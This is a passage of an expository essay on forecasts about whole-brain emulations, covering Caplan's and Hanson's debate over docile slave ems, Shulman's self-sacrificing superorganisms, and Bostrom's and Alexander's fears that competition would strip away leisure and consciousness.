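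These are only tendencies, and an employer choosing from billions of people could find some who were both docile and calm. But requiring calm as well would shrink the pool again, with the same kind of loss as in the calculation above.

In *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that employers would make docility a top priority only if rebellion were common and expensive. In that case, slaves would be a poor investment compared with free workers. Owners who prevented rebellion by choosing extremely docile people would get workers who were bad at taking the initiative, thinking carefully and persuading others.

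This works against extreme docility, but moderate docility might reduce output very little. Copying also makes rebellion more dangerous than it was on a plantation. A million copies of one resentful founder would share the resentment and could all act on it at once, so a cautious owner might give up some output for loyalty even if revolts were rare.

Hanson has a similar answer to the idea that the best worker would never stop working or think about anything else. In his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, he argues that people who take breaks get more done, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that friendships help people at work. If he is right, competition would preserve some of the personal life that Caplan expects it to remove.

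### The history of slavery

Caplan had told Hanson to read the economics of slavery, so Hanson wrote a quick review of it. He concluded that slaves were usually a minority, and estimated that they made up about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Most slaves were captured in war, and outside the American South their numbers usually dwindled until another war replenished them, probably because interest rates were too high for raising slave children to be profitable. He expected modern trends against slavery, such as more complex jobs and better credit markets, to continue among ems, although monitoring and preventing escape would get easier.

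The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found several mistakes in Robin Hanson's account of slavery. Slaves were at least 25% of the population in Southern states such as Tennessee, and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Robin Hanson had dismissed sexual exploitation as a motive for slavery, saying that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies, but in some interviews with former slaves as many as 10% said their father was white. Bradley Hansen also knew of no historian who treated indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery.

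Hanson used the rarity of slavery as evidence that it was seldom the most efficient arrangement. But most people in South Carolina were enslaved, so slavery could dominate a regional economy when the crop and the law favored it.

Hanson wondered why Southern owners didn't let slaves buy their freedom and repay the price over time. He suggested that credit markets might have failed or, more plausibly, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Bradley Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed the purchase of slaves. Credit for slave-owners doesn't show that slaves could have borrowed too, but his correction does make the explanation based on control more likely, which helps Caplan's case.

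In an earlier Overcoming Bias post, *Self-Control Is Slavery*, Hanson quoted evidence that slavery could be productive. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that farms using slave labour were 28% more productive than free Southern farms and 40% more than free Northern ones. Planters organised field hands into disciplined teams, like an assembly line, and the drivers who set the pace were themselves slaves. Planters also put two thirds of the slave population to work, including the young and the old, compared with one third of the free population.

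Other economic historians have disputed these estimates since the 1970s, partly because the value of cotton may explain some of the apparent efficiency. Even if the estimates are right, they apply to field work, where an overseer could see who was falling behind. They lend some support to Caplan's forecast for large, uniform em occupations, but very little for software design or law.

Slave prices offer some evidence for both sides. Hanson reports that buyers paid more for slaves with artisan skills, and also for slaves whose sellers guaranteed they would not run away. The guarantee is the closest thing to a measure of docility in his review, and it suggests that buyers valued reliability as well as skill.

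In the Overcoming Bias post that quotes Fogel and Engerman, Hanson argued that schools, propaganda and mass media had since made free people willing to accept similar discipline in industry. "The schooled humans of industry would willingly obey like enslaved farmers", he wrote, and he guessed that self-control might have doubled industrial productivity. So Hanson thinks that one kind of obedience, turning up on time and doing as one is told, has made workers far more productive. He disagrees with Caplan about how much further employers could take it before the work suffered.

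### Whether docile ems would be safe

Caplan regards his forecast as good news. If ems feel nothing, and selection has made them docile, humans would be "fabulously rich and safe". He thinks Hanson's more assertive ems would be far more dangerous. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in one human year, the chance of a seizure that year would be around 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope for humans, not a guarantee.

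Caplan and Hanson debated this in October 2016 at the Soho Forum, a New York debate series, where Hanson defended the claim that robots would eventually dominate the world and eliminate humans' ability to earn wages. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30%. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant at most 30% and wasn't sure what he had actually said.

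Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, reports that Caplan compared choosing founders to breeding dogs from wolves. Caplan also doubted that many people would accept biological death so that a computer simulation of them could exist. Hanson replied that people would find this more attractive once others had done it and their ems seemed like real people. Equal numbers in the audience switched to each side.

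Caplan's doubt that many people would volunteer conflicts with the rest of his case. If few people will agree to a fatal scan, those who do can demand good terms, and employers can't be choosy about docility. His comparison with dogs is also overstated. Breeders changed wolves over many generations, but an employer choosing founders can only pick the most docile people who already exist. To make the copies more docile than that, the employer would have to train or edit them, which Hanson expects to change them only modestly. Caplan's suggestion that ems would end up close to designed AI depends on how much training and editing could change them.

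Docility would also protect an em's owner better than it protects other people, because the owner might order the em to harm someone else. If McCluskey is right about speed, em managers would make most decisions without human instructions to obey. He was less sure that they would feel empathy for humans than for their em employees.

### What divides Caplan and Hanson

Caplan and Hanson disagree mainly on two separate points. Caplan thinks owners would set the terms on which ems lived, while Hanson thinks volunteers would. Caplan also thinks obedience would make ems more profitable in nearly every job, while Hanson thinks too much obedience would reduce output in complex jobs.

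Caplan and Hanson could each be right about who sets the terms for ems but wrong about how obedience affects their work, or the reverse. If owners set the terms but obedience harmed complex work, ems might be slaves with strong personalities, and their owners might manage them with rewards and a good deal of freedom, as with the skilled slaves in Hanson's review. If ems had full legal rights but obedience raised output, employers would still hire the obedient ones and leave the others without work, so the population could become docile even without slavery.

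Legal status would therefore greatly affect how ems were treated, but it would have less effect on what they were like. Hanson allows that ems may be "somewhat more submissive and workaholic" than workers today. Caplan's forecast requires a much larger difference, which is best supported for routine work that an owner can easily measure.

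## Shulman's forecast of copies that sacrifice themselves for their group

Shulman expected selection to favour workers who accept deletion because it serves a group they belong to, whereas the servants in Caplan's forecast would obey an owner whose aims they need not share. He called a group of related emulations a superorganism if all its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He compared these groups to social insects and to the cells of a body in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk he gave in Oxford in January 2010. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend the hive usually dies. This behaviour could evolve because the hive is full of her relatives, and copies of one mind are more alike than any two bees.

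### What an employer gains from deletion

People's output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they produce nothing while asleep. If an emulation saves its state regularly, its employer can pick the saved state from when it worked best. Whenever a short task comes in, the employer starts a copy from that state, deletes it when the task is done, and gives the hardware to the next fresh copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. For a longer job, one copy could first read the background material and save its state, and short-lived copies started from that state would do the rest.

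Suppose an emulated lawyer works 12 hours a day and averages one page an hour, or 12 pages a day, but writes a page and a half in her best hour. If the same computer instead ran around the clock, starting a fresh copy of her from the beginning of that best hour every hour, it would produce 36 pages a day. Output would triple, but 24 copies would be deleted each day and nothing they learned would be kept. The threefold gain matches the upper end of Hanson's estimate of the savings from short-lived copies, which he calls spurs.

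Deletion also makes the mass training experiments described earlier more practical, because it frees the weaker copies' hardware for the next round. Shulman extended the idea to software changes that mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. He expected most of these changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so only a group that could delete its failures could practically search for the few that help. Some discoveries would work only on the mind they came from. The more discoveries were like this, the longer a superorganism would keep its lead, because rivals couldn't apply them to their own workers.

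### Testing loyalty and resetting copies

An organisation could look for trustworthy motives in the same way. All copies made from one saved state begin with the same loyalties. Testers can put some copies through psychological examinations and staged temptations, watch the software while the copies respond, and keep the saved state only if they behave well. The organisation can then make a million more copies from that state.

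The test results become less reliable as the copies gain experience. After a year, a million guards who started out identical will have had different experiences, and some may have changed their minds about whom they serve. Shulman's remedy is to reset the copies by replacing each one, after a short time, with a fresh copy from the tested state. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy this way, with perhaps one such official for every other resident. Shulman noted that it could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

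### How they would outcompete other workers

An employer could try to delete copies who object, but Shulman expected self-concerned copies to prefer escape. The employer would then have to guard them, bargain with them or put up with poor work. With willing copies, none of this would be necessary. In the earlier example, a 5% difference in output was enough to leave worker B unable to pay for hardware, and a threefold difference would have the same effect much sooner. Shulman concluded that superorganisms "of one sort or another" could easily become the majority of an unregulated emulation population.

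Superorganisms would also find it easier to recover the cost of training. If an improved emulation copies itself as fast as it can, its wage soon falls to subsistence and whoever paid for the improvement gets little back. Copyright law could limit the copying, but Shulman thought firms would be more tempted to pirate emulations than any software today, because labour would make up so much of their costs. Members of a superorganism would limit their own copying without legal enforcement, since they would all want the group to earn enough for its next experiment.

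Shulman thought a country that banned these practices might put itself at a serious disadvantage. If one economy doubles every three weeks and another every four, the faster one gains a fourfold lead in 24 weeks. Countries with bans might drop them or come under the influence of countries without them. Shulman made an exception for a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could restrain the competition everywhere.

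### Which attitudes would spread

Shulman thought many combinations of values and beliefs could lead an emulation to accept deletion. For example, it might believe that the end of one copy isn't a death, or that its cause is worth dying for.

The work of the philosopher Derek Parfit supports the first belief. He argued that what matters in survival is Relation R, not identity. Roughly, you have this relation to a later person who remembers what you did, holds your beliefs, shares your character and acts on your plans. Parfit called direct links of this kind psychological connectedness. A woman of 80 may have few direct links to herself at eight, but each year of her life is strongly linked to the next, and this overlapping chain is psychological continuity. The links must have the right cause, but any cause may count as the right one. If so, a scanner and a computer could preserve what matters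 as well as a living brain does.

Suppose an employer copies an emulation at nine o'clock and deletes the copy at ten. Nobody will remember that hour, but another copy made from the nine o'clock state has everything else. Shulman suggests that people who care about psychological similarity might find this no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. They would presumably mind much more if the copy had lived for 20 years. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly treats whether a restored backup is the same person as a matter of degree in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*.

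Relation R doesn't fully settle the matter, because nobody continues directly from the deleted copy. The chain of continuity runs from that copy back to nine o'clock and then forward along another branch. A person could agree with Parfit about what matters in survival and still think the deleted copy had no future.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that someone can survive uploading only if a person is something like a book, which can exist in many copies. He adds that the leading theories of personal identity are incompatible with this view of persons. If people are like books, destroying one copy matters little while others remain. A founder who agrees to a fatal scan because she expects to survive it may therefore already hold most of the view that Shulman's argument needs, while a founder who expects to die and only wants to leave copies behind may not.

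Devotion could also lead copies to sacrifice themselves. Shulman's example is a soldier willing to die for her country once, who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges actions purely by their consequences might accept being replaced by a copy that would do more good. Shulman expected the best candidates to combine such views and values with skill at their work.

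In addition to the selection of people, training after scanning could alter minds to strengthen these attitudes. Even a rather selfish founder would have a reason to want this. If A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both, A will do best if B and C also care equally about each other.

Having the same outlook isn't enough to make a superorganism. As a reader of Hanson's reply to Shulman pointed out, a million copies who all put the individual first would gain little from agreeing about it. Shulman's forecast also leaves open much of what these emulations would value, including their shared aim. A group could devote itself to a religion, a nation or the welfare of animals, as long as the aim didn't stop its members from working and copying themselves productively.

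### How common these views are among philosophers

Shulman's evidence that such people already exist came from a survey of philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009. One question asked about Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere out of new matter. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports answers from 931 of the 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries. Slightly more philosophers thought the traveller survives than thought she dies. About a third favoured a psychological view of personal identity.

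Bourget and Chalmers ran a larger survey in 2020, with 1,785 respondents, and added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. The table counts philosophers who accept an answer together with those who only lean towards it.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
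| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Most of the apparent rise in "death" answers comes from surveying a wider range of departments and counting skipped questions differently. At departments comparable to those in the first survey, with skipped questions counted the same way, 36.0% chose survival and 34.3% chose death in 2020. On the question about uploading, which is closer to Shulman's subject, philosophers who expected death outnumbered those who expected survival by about two to one.

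Neither question is about a copy that is deleted while other copies keep running. Shulman acknowledged this about the teletransporter question, and took the answers only as a sign that many people are open to broad accounts of survival. Philosophers may also differ from the people employers would want to scan, and someone who accepts Relation R in a survey might feel differently ten minutes before being deleted.

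But these attitudes could be fairly rare and still spread. Suppose a quarter of all people would accept deletion, and that this is unrelated to ability. Employers would choose the best thousand founders from 2.5 billion people instead of ten billion. On the bell curve used earlier, these founders would average about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, compared with 5.4 for the best thousand overall. If each standard deviation is again worth a fifth of average output, they would produce 2% or 3% less. If only one person in a thousand would accept deletion, the loss would be about 14%, as with the willing servants. Both losses are small compared with a threefold gain. Employers could also copy candidates and watch how they actually behave.

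### Two powers at war

Shulman uses a hypothetical war to show how much this attitude could matter outside the labour market. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and either could completely destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. If the inhabitants care mainly about themselves, attacking would be a disaster, since each faces a 90% chance of death. Shulman argues that for a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than everyday deletion, because it could quickly replace them. The threat of retaliation might therefore not deter it.

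The example leaves out other countries. An economy that doubles every three weeks needs about ten weeks to grow tenfold and make up the loss. But a neutral country growing at the same rate would also grow tenfold in that time, so the attacker would still have only a tenth of its former size relative to that country. The attacker could do better by capturing enough from its enemy, and Shulman does assume that it rebuilds with the spoils of war. That assumption is hard to reconcile with an attack that completely destroys the other side. Even a superorganism would have a strong reason not to attack if a third power were nearby.

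Emulations may not need shared aims to be as bold as Shulman describes. Selfish emulations could keep safe backups, and if they saw being restored from one as survival, they would have much less to fear from retaliation. Hanson writes in his book that emulations need not fear death but would still fear the destruction that war brings.

### Hanson's reply

In a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agreed with Shulman that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that it requires shared values. Creatures with different values can coordinate through property, contracts and trade, and even those with identical values can coordinate badly. For example, farmers whose land didn't produce enough long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often outcompeted them, though neither group was devoted to the other.

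Hanson thought contracts would work especially well for ems, because an em could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy, and the copy would remember agreeing. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Hanson accepted that this would select for people who can live peacefully with such a deal, but he thought it would require much less selection than producing loyal devotion to a superorganism would.

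He also doubted that shared values would make property law unnecessary. Copies who cared about one another might steal from each other less, but other clans might still rob or enslave them, so they would need courts and police for protection. Using the same courts and police for disputes within a clan would cost little extra.

Hanson read Shulman as assuming that a mind's values are like a small file, which a large system can duplicate using almost no resources. Hanson thought keeping values the same could take far more, because it was far from obvious that values can be separated from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He added that genetic and cultural evolution had long been making humans more loyal to their teams, so pushing loyalty further would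 probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson objects that resetting discards specialised learning. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their knowledge. The em that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A superorganism that used one template for law, accounting and programming could lose all three markets, especially if the specialists were also willing to make short-lived copies.

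Finally, Hanson pointed out that values are usually more uniform in small groups than in large ones: more so within one brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. Even if the benefits of sharing values outweighed the costs, he would expect the groups that share them to grow somewhat, but not to include the whole world. He suspected that the Singularity Institute, which published Shulman's paper and expected a single powerful mind to rule the future, had distracted Shulman from thinking about real em life.

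Hanson later added that training would have some natural efficient scale, at which all the workers in a range of tasks would be copies of one intensely trained em. He accepted that these copies would agree on values more easily and so could coordinate a bit better, but he saw no particular reason for this to extend to larger scales.

### Points that Hanson left unanswered

Hanson's argument about scale is strongest against a superorganism that covers the whole world. Shulman's forecast for the labour market only requires groups about the size of a clan, or even just the members of a clan who share an occupation. Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, and he comes close to predicting such groups when he adds his point about training.

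His examples of large groups with conflicting values are also mostly groups whose members differ from the start. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, but they share nearly all their genes and mostly serve the body. This suggests that a group's size matters less when its members are copies. Emulations would still become different from one another as they gained experience, which is why Shulman's argument depends so heavily on resetting them.

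Shulman could partly answer the objection about specialisation by letting a group keep many templates, perhaps one for tax law and another for bridge design, and reset the copies of each every day. His proposal to save a new state after a copy has learned the background to a job is already similar. But the tax lawyer and the engineer might have trained separately for years, so the group would have to check that they still wanted the same things. Hanson may well be right that this would be expensive.

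Contracts are weakest where courts can't enforce them. Shulman stressed the advantages superorganisms would have in politics and other areas that the law handles badly, and no court can hold two countries to an agreement when one is about to attack the other. Courts might also refuse to enforce a contract to end one's own life. Employers could then rely only on copies who still agreed when the time came, so a law meant to protect copies from unwanted deletion would increase the advantage of copies willing to be deleted.

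Even an enforceable contract might not secure good work. The owner of the hardware can stop a copy at ten o'clock, but a copy working as a lawyer may write a poor brief if it dreads being stopped. Hanson also says that contracts and property could cheaply achieve most of the gains Shulman describes, including those from the mass training experiments. He doesn't discuss how many people would sign up for experiments that might leave many of their copies mentally ill.

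### Why Hanson's spurs need a similar attitude

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to be comfortable making spurs. They would see the end of a spur as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Since he expects spurs to do most of the work, the economy he describes depends on workers with this attitude almost as much as Shulman's does.

Hanson's forecast requires a milder form of self-sacrifice, because a spur usually gives up an hour or a day. An em who makes spurs doesn't have to put her clan's interests above her own. She can be quite selfish, as long as her idea of herself includes the copy that carries on.

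Spurs might also have alternatives to deletion. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a spur that retired at a thousandth of its working speed would cost about a thousandth as much to run. These costs would still add up, because a thousand hours of retirement would cost about as much as an hour of work, and a busy em would keep adding retired spurs. Saving a spur's state without running it would be cheaper still. A founder who refused deletion might agree to storage with some chance of revival, so employers would not have to select as strongly for people who don't mind being deleted.

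The comparison with forgetting is open to the same doubt as Relation R, since a person who forgets a party at least still exists the next morning. But competition only requires an em to keep making spurs that do their work and stop, whether or not the em is right about this. Ems who thought of stopping as forgetting could do as well in the labour market as ems who thought they were dying for a good cause.

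An em who doesn't mind losing an hour could still fight hard to keep the past ten years of her life, or refuse to risk most of her clan in a war. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins, but to put more of their energy into identifying with their particular jobs, teams and associates. Such ems could make spurs every day without forming the kind of group that Shulman describes.

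## Bostrom's and Alexander's fear that selection removes what people value

Hanson and Shulman mostly assume that emulations would remain recognisable people, with some human traits strengthened and others weakened. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked whether competition might eventually leave no people at all, or only people whose lives contained little of value.

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view. On this view, life has progressed from single cells to creatures with language and science, so people can trust evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, to keep improving things. He objects that this progress may owe a lot to luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, every observer would still live on a planet where it had gone well. His main objection is that even if the trend is reliable, complexity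 and intelligence could keep increasing while everything people value disappears.

He says we have no strong reason to think that evolution would or wouldn't take such a course by default, and he recommends agnosticism. To restore the Panglossian view, a critic would therefore need good reasons to be confident that these scenarios won't happen, not just the impression that they sound unlikely.

### Outsourced minds and joyless work

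In Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, some people become emulations, which he calls "uploads", and make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate the parts of an emulated brain that do particular jobs, and to connect these modules to modules from other brains. An upload who needs to do her accounts can then rent time on an arithmetic module. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan her goals and manage her life. Modules that follow a common standard are more profitable because they work with more partners, so modules become more alike. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

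Each step saves money, and it's hard to say at which one the person ceases to exist. But the final result may contain no conscious beings. Bostrom compares it to a corporation, which can be extremely complex but is valued by most people only for the sake of the people in it. A network of modules could be like a corporation without any people. He calls this "an uninhabited society", with great wealth and nobody to benefit from it. He doesn't object to silicon replacing neurons, and a world of conscious machines would not be uninhabited.

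Bostrom raises the main difficulty himself. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most efficient unit might then be about the size of a human mind. Economists similarly argue that firms do some tasks themselves because negotiating with outsiders and checking their work would cost too much. But Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on units the size of a human mind being the most efficient. Human minds may be the best arrangement only for brains that can't copy their parts or exchange signals quickly with parts of other brains.

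In Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life enjoyable. His list of what people enjoy for its own sake includes humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, philosophy, friendship, parenting and sport. He suggests that success might come to depend on "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Selection of persons alone could bring this about if a few productive founders were willing to live that way, whereas outsourcing would require radically altering minds.

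### Why tastes that once paid might stop paying

People enjoy jokes and friendship partly because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and have children. Bostrom argues that this enjoyment need not help an upload get copied.

He argues that human nature is already out of balance with present selection. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough to make them reproduce, but contraception has weakened the link between sex and having children. If technology and society stayed the same, people would probably evolve a stronger wish for children or a dislike of birth control. Culture can have the same effect faster. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, average about nine children per woman.

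Like Hanson in 1994, Bostrom thinks copying would remove the delay of slow human generations. A population of uploads might double in days, so unprofitable tastes could become rare quickly.

Bostrom doubts that uploads would need to show off through art and play, a need that could otherwise help those activities survive. Such displays are convincing because they are hard to fake. A sick peacock couldn't grow an impressive tail, and a dull person would struggle to give a witty speech. But many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads could copy themselves without a mate. Auditors might also be able to inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. The displays that survived might have no value in themselves, like the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs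 competed by destroying their own wealth.

Hanson partly agrees. He expects ems to show off less than people do now, because they would be poorer and know each other better. But he also expects clans to pay for young members to do impressive things that their older copies can brag about. This could preserve some art, although one performance might be enough for a whole clan.

### Agents who spend on what they enjoy

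Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic", from a Greek word for flourishing, if they remain conscious and keep interests beyond work. Their rivals, the fitness-maximizers, spend everything on growth and copying. According to Bostrom, the eudaemonic agents could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps in the same numbers, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would use up matter and energy that others could have enjoyed.

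The eudaemonic agents' share of wealth can shrink quickly. Suppose each side starts with half of all wealth and nobody steals. The fitness-maximizers reinvest everything and double their wealth every three weeks. The eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of their income on enjoyment, so their wealth grows at nine tenths of that rate. After 30 weeks, the fitness-maximizers have doubled their wealth ten times and the eudaemonic agents nine times, so the eudaemonic agents have a third of the total. After two years, they have about 8%.

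But they would be more than two billion times richer than when they started. While growth lasts, a falling share does them little harm. It becomes serious once there is no more matter or sunlight to claim, because the share then determines how much enjoyment is possible. Bostrom accepts that agents without eudaemonic interests, such as robots that own property but feel nothing, could even benefit the others if they increased the total.

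Only agents who own something can lose in this milder way. Rich humans and early ems with savings could keep spending a tenth of their income on music, but an em earning a near-subsistence wage has no income to spare.

Bostrom thinks error-checking could prevent random changes in copied minds, but growing up, learning and adding new abilities could still turn someone into a fitness-maximizer. Some people alive today would also happily upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure to make more copies. Their copies would spread even if nobody altered them. He concludes that only a global authority could reliably change what competition rewards.

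### Alexander's argument about altered minds

Alexander described the general pattern in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they all value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest must do the same or be replaced. In an example that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill. Until customers find out or the government bans the pesticide, growers who refuse to use it are at a disadvantage.

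Physical limits help slow this process. Even a ruthless employer has to let workers sleep. In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Alexander argued that emulation would remove many of these limits. He accepted that Hanson's ems might be happy, since employers would copy people who like hard work. He worried more about what would happen once employers could alter the ems.

Many of the tweaks that Hanson expects would resemble psychiatric drugs, but Alexander thinks they would be much more powerful. A tweak could act on one small region of the brain, there would be no body for it to harm, and a saved copy could replace a mind that it damaged. Like Shulman, Alexander points out that researchers could experiment on thousands of copies. The researchers would also avoid the two main obstacles to experiments on living brains, the difficulty of operating without killing the patient and the laws against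 trying.

Hanson suggested that many productive ems might accept a tweak that suppressed their interest in sex. Alexander answered that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he expected the tweak "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em". He also expected employers to give every worker the equivalent of a stimulant such as Adderall, and to increase the dose for any worker who began to think about philosophy, until daydreaming became impossible.

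His last example is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. He thought questions about leisure would become irrelevant if ems controlled the stimulation themselves, but that ems would be worse off than slaves if employers controlled it, because they might never want to think about anything except the task. Competition would probably favour control by employers, since an em who could feel pleasure at will might stop working.

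Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between a world that used all these tweaks and what he called the Ascended Economy, an idea he took from the writer Nick Land. In that economy, companies run by algorithms trade only with one another, and people's wishes play no part. He wasn't sure what it would even mean for the altered ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

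In *Ascended Economy?*, a follow-up on the same blog, Alexander wrote that he "probably went too far". He imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to mine steel, each selling to the other forever. He now thought such loops would form mainly by accident, because companies exist to satisfy human customers and humans are the ultimate shareholders. This makes an economy with no purpose less likely, but it doesn't help the workers much, because an economy could serve human customers very well with workers who wanted nothing but their next task.

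### How far and how soon minds can be altered

Hanson and Alexander agree that competition would favour useful tweaks to minds, and that a weaker sex drive might be one of them. They disagree about how far and how soon minds could be altered, and about whether the activities Alexander fears would disappear reduce output at all.

Hanson forecasts modest changes, in which inclinations weaken but no whole human capacity is lost. His forecast depends on brains being too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully. He expects the most entrenched features of the mind to last longest: those that support social life, embody shared standards or are common to most mammals.

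In his Overcoming Bias reply to Alexander, Hanson adds that human behaviours and mental modules exist because they helped people's ancestors to compete, so it would make more sense to repair them and find new uses for them than to throw most of them out. His example is Alexander, who works full-time as a psychiatrist and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress Alexander's interest in sex and keep his mind from wandering would make him much more productive. He thinks an em economy would want many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is".

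Bostrom agrees that these inclinations were useful in the past, so their history can't settle whether they will stay useful. It does suggest that they would be hard to replace, because the rest of the mind developed alongside them. This is a good reason to expect human minds to last for a while, and Hanson doesn't claim much more. He says he isn't offering long-term assurances, and he limits his doubts about thoughtless workers to the early em era.

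Hanson defended the claim about complexity in more detail in June 2016, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a discussion on the Extropy mailing list. He compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the instructions a machine runs, without the source code its programmers wrote. Even with dozens of such programs, he argued, working out a clean general version would be very hard.

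Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles. He pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can already bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord to move a limb. Hanson answered that some software learns too and is still hard to untangle, and that one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than most programs.

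Hanson has the stronger argument about taking minds apart. Engineers can use the electrodes to read a useful signal from a brain, but this does not show that they can remove one person's judgement and connect it to another person's memory. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario would require something close to that.

Alexander's scenario requires much less. Antidepressants already weaken sexual desire in many people, though nobody fully understands how the brain produces it. Trial and error on copies could find many more such changes. Hanson's argument from complexity therefore counts more against outsourced minds than against drugged ones, and does little to rule out All-Work-And-No-Fun.

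Small changes could also add up. If each of Hanson's 1,000 useful tweaks raised output by a tenth of a percent and their effects compounded, together they would multiply output by about 2.7. But the tweaks might interfere with one another, as drugs often do, so that a mind could use only some of them.

Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two of calendar time, but ems would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed and so experience one or two thousand years. Experiments on emulated minds would also run at em speed, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for human subjects. Alterations would remain modest throughout the era only if they were so difficult that a thousand years of research brought little progress. It is easier to believe that they would remain modest for the first few calendar months.

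### What leisure costs

Worker C, in the earlier example, lost out because it spent a tenth of its running time on leisure. An em that does this and produces 100 units per hour of work averages 90 units per hour of running time. If the leisure adds nothing to output, a rival that takes none can charge about 10% less.

If leisure improves the em's work so that it produces 111 units in each working hour, it averages about 100 over its whole running time, and the rival that never rests has no advantage. If leisure raises hourly output by more than about 11%, the rival loses the job.

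Rest may well do better than that. Alexander's review quotes Hanson's book as saying that fatigue reduces mental performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute. Hanson concludes that about a tenth of the workday should be breaks. If fatigue built up at that rate through 12 hours without a break, a worker would average only 64% of her fresh performance. With six minutes of rest after each hour of work, she would average about 88%, even counting the breaks as lost time, and would produce nearly 40% more. Fatigue probably doesn't build up at a constant rate for 12 hours, but the gain is large enough to allow for a good deal of error.

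With copying, an employer can instead run an hour-long spur that starts fresh and needs no breaks. The spur averages 97% of fresh performance and produces about 10% more than the worker who rests, for the same hardware cost. Alexander goes further and describes an em that takes a holiday every day while its employer makes a thousand copies of it each morning. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully until the employer deletes it. Competition would then preserve a liking for leisure, but about 99.9% of these ems would be at work at any moment.

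This works only for short tasks. A manager or an engineer who has to remember last month's decisions can't start from the same saved morning every day, so she would still need rest. But the first few minutes of a break may restore a lot of concentration and the last few very little, so competition would favour employers who shortened breaks until the last minute of rest added as much output as another minute of work would.

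The worker's choice of break activity would matter economically only through its effect on her output. If a nap restored her as well as an hour of music, she would have no economic reason to keep the music. Hanson's evidence about breaks therefore supports the survival of rest much more strongly than the survival of art. His point that love and friendship help people at work has a similar limit, because competition would favour friendships that improve a worker's output over other friendships.

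The pressure would be weaker in jobs that pay well above the cost of hardware, but somebody would probably still look for a cheaper worker. One reader of Hanson's reply imagined researchers who develop an em that does the same work with 10% less processing power. If its copies took over an industry, the researchers could collect 5% of that industry's wages as a fee until somebody found a better em. They would have the same incentive to develop an em that benefited more from its breaks, so the search for savings might not always reduce leisure.

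### Whether the workers would be unhappy

A population without leisure would not necessarily be miserable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns readers not to project their own feelings onto an emulated worker (the blog Qualia Computing reprinted the passage as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* in 2017). Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but that doesn't establish whether a typical emulation would suffer or enjoy its work.

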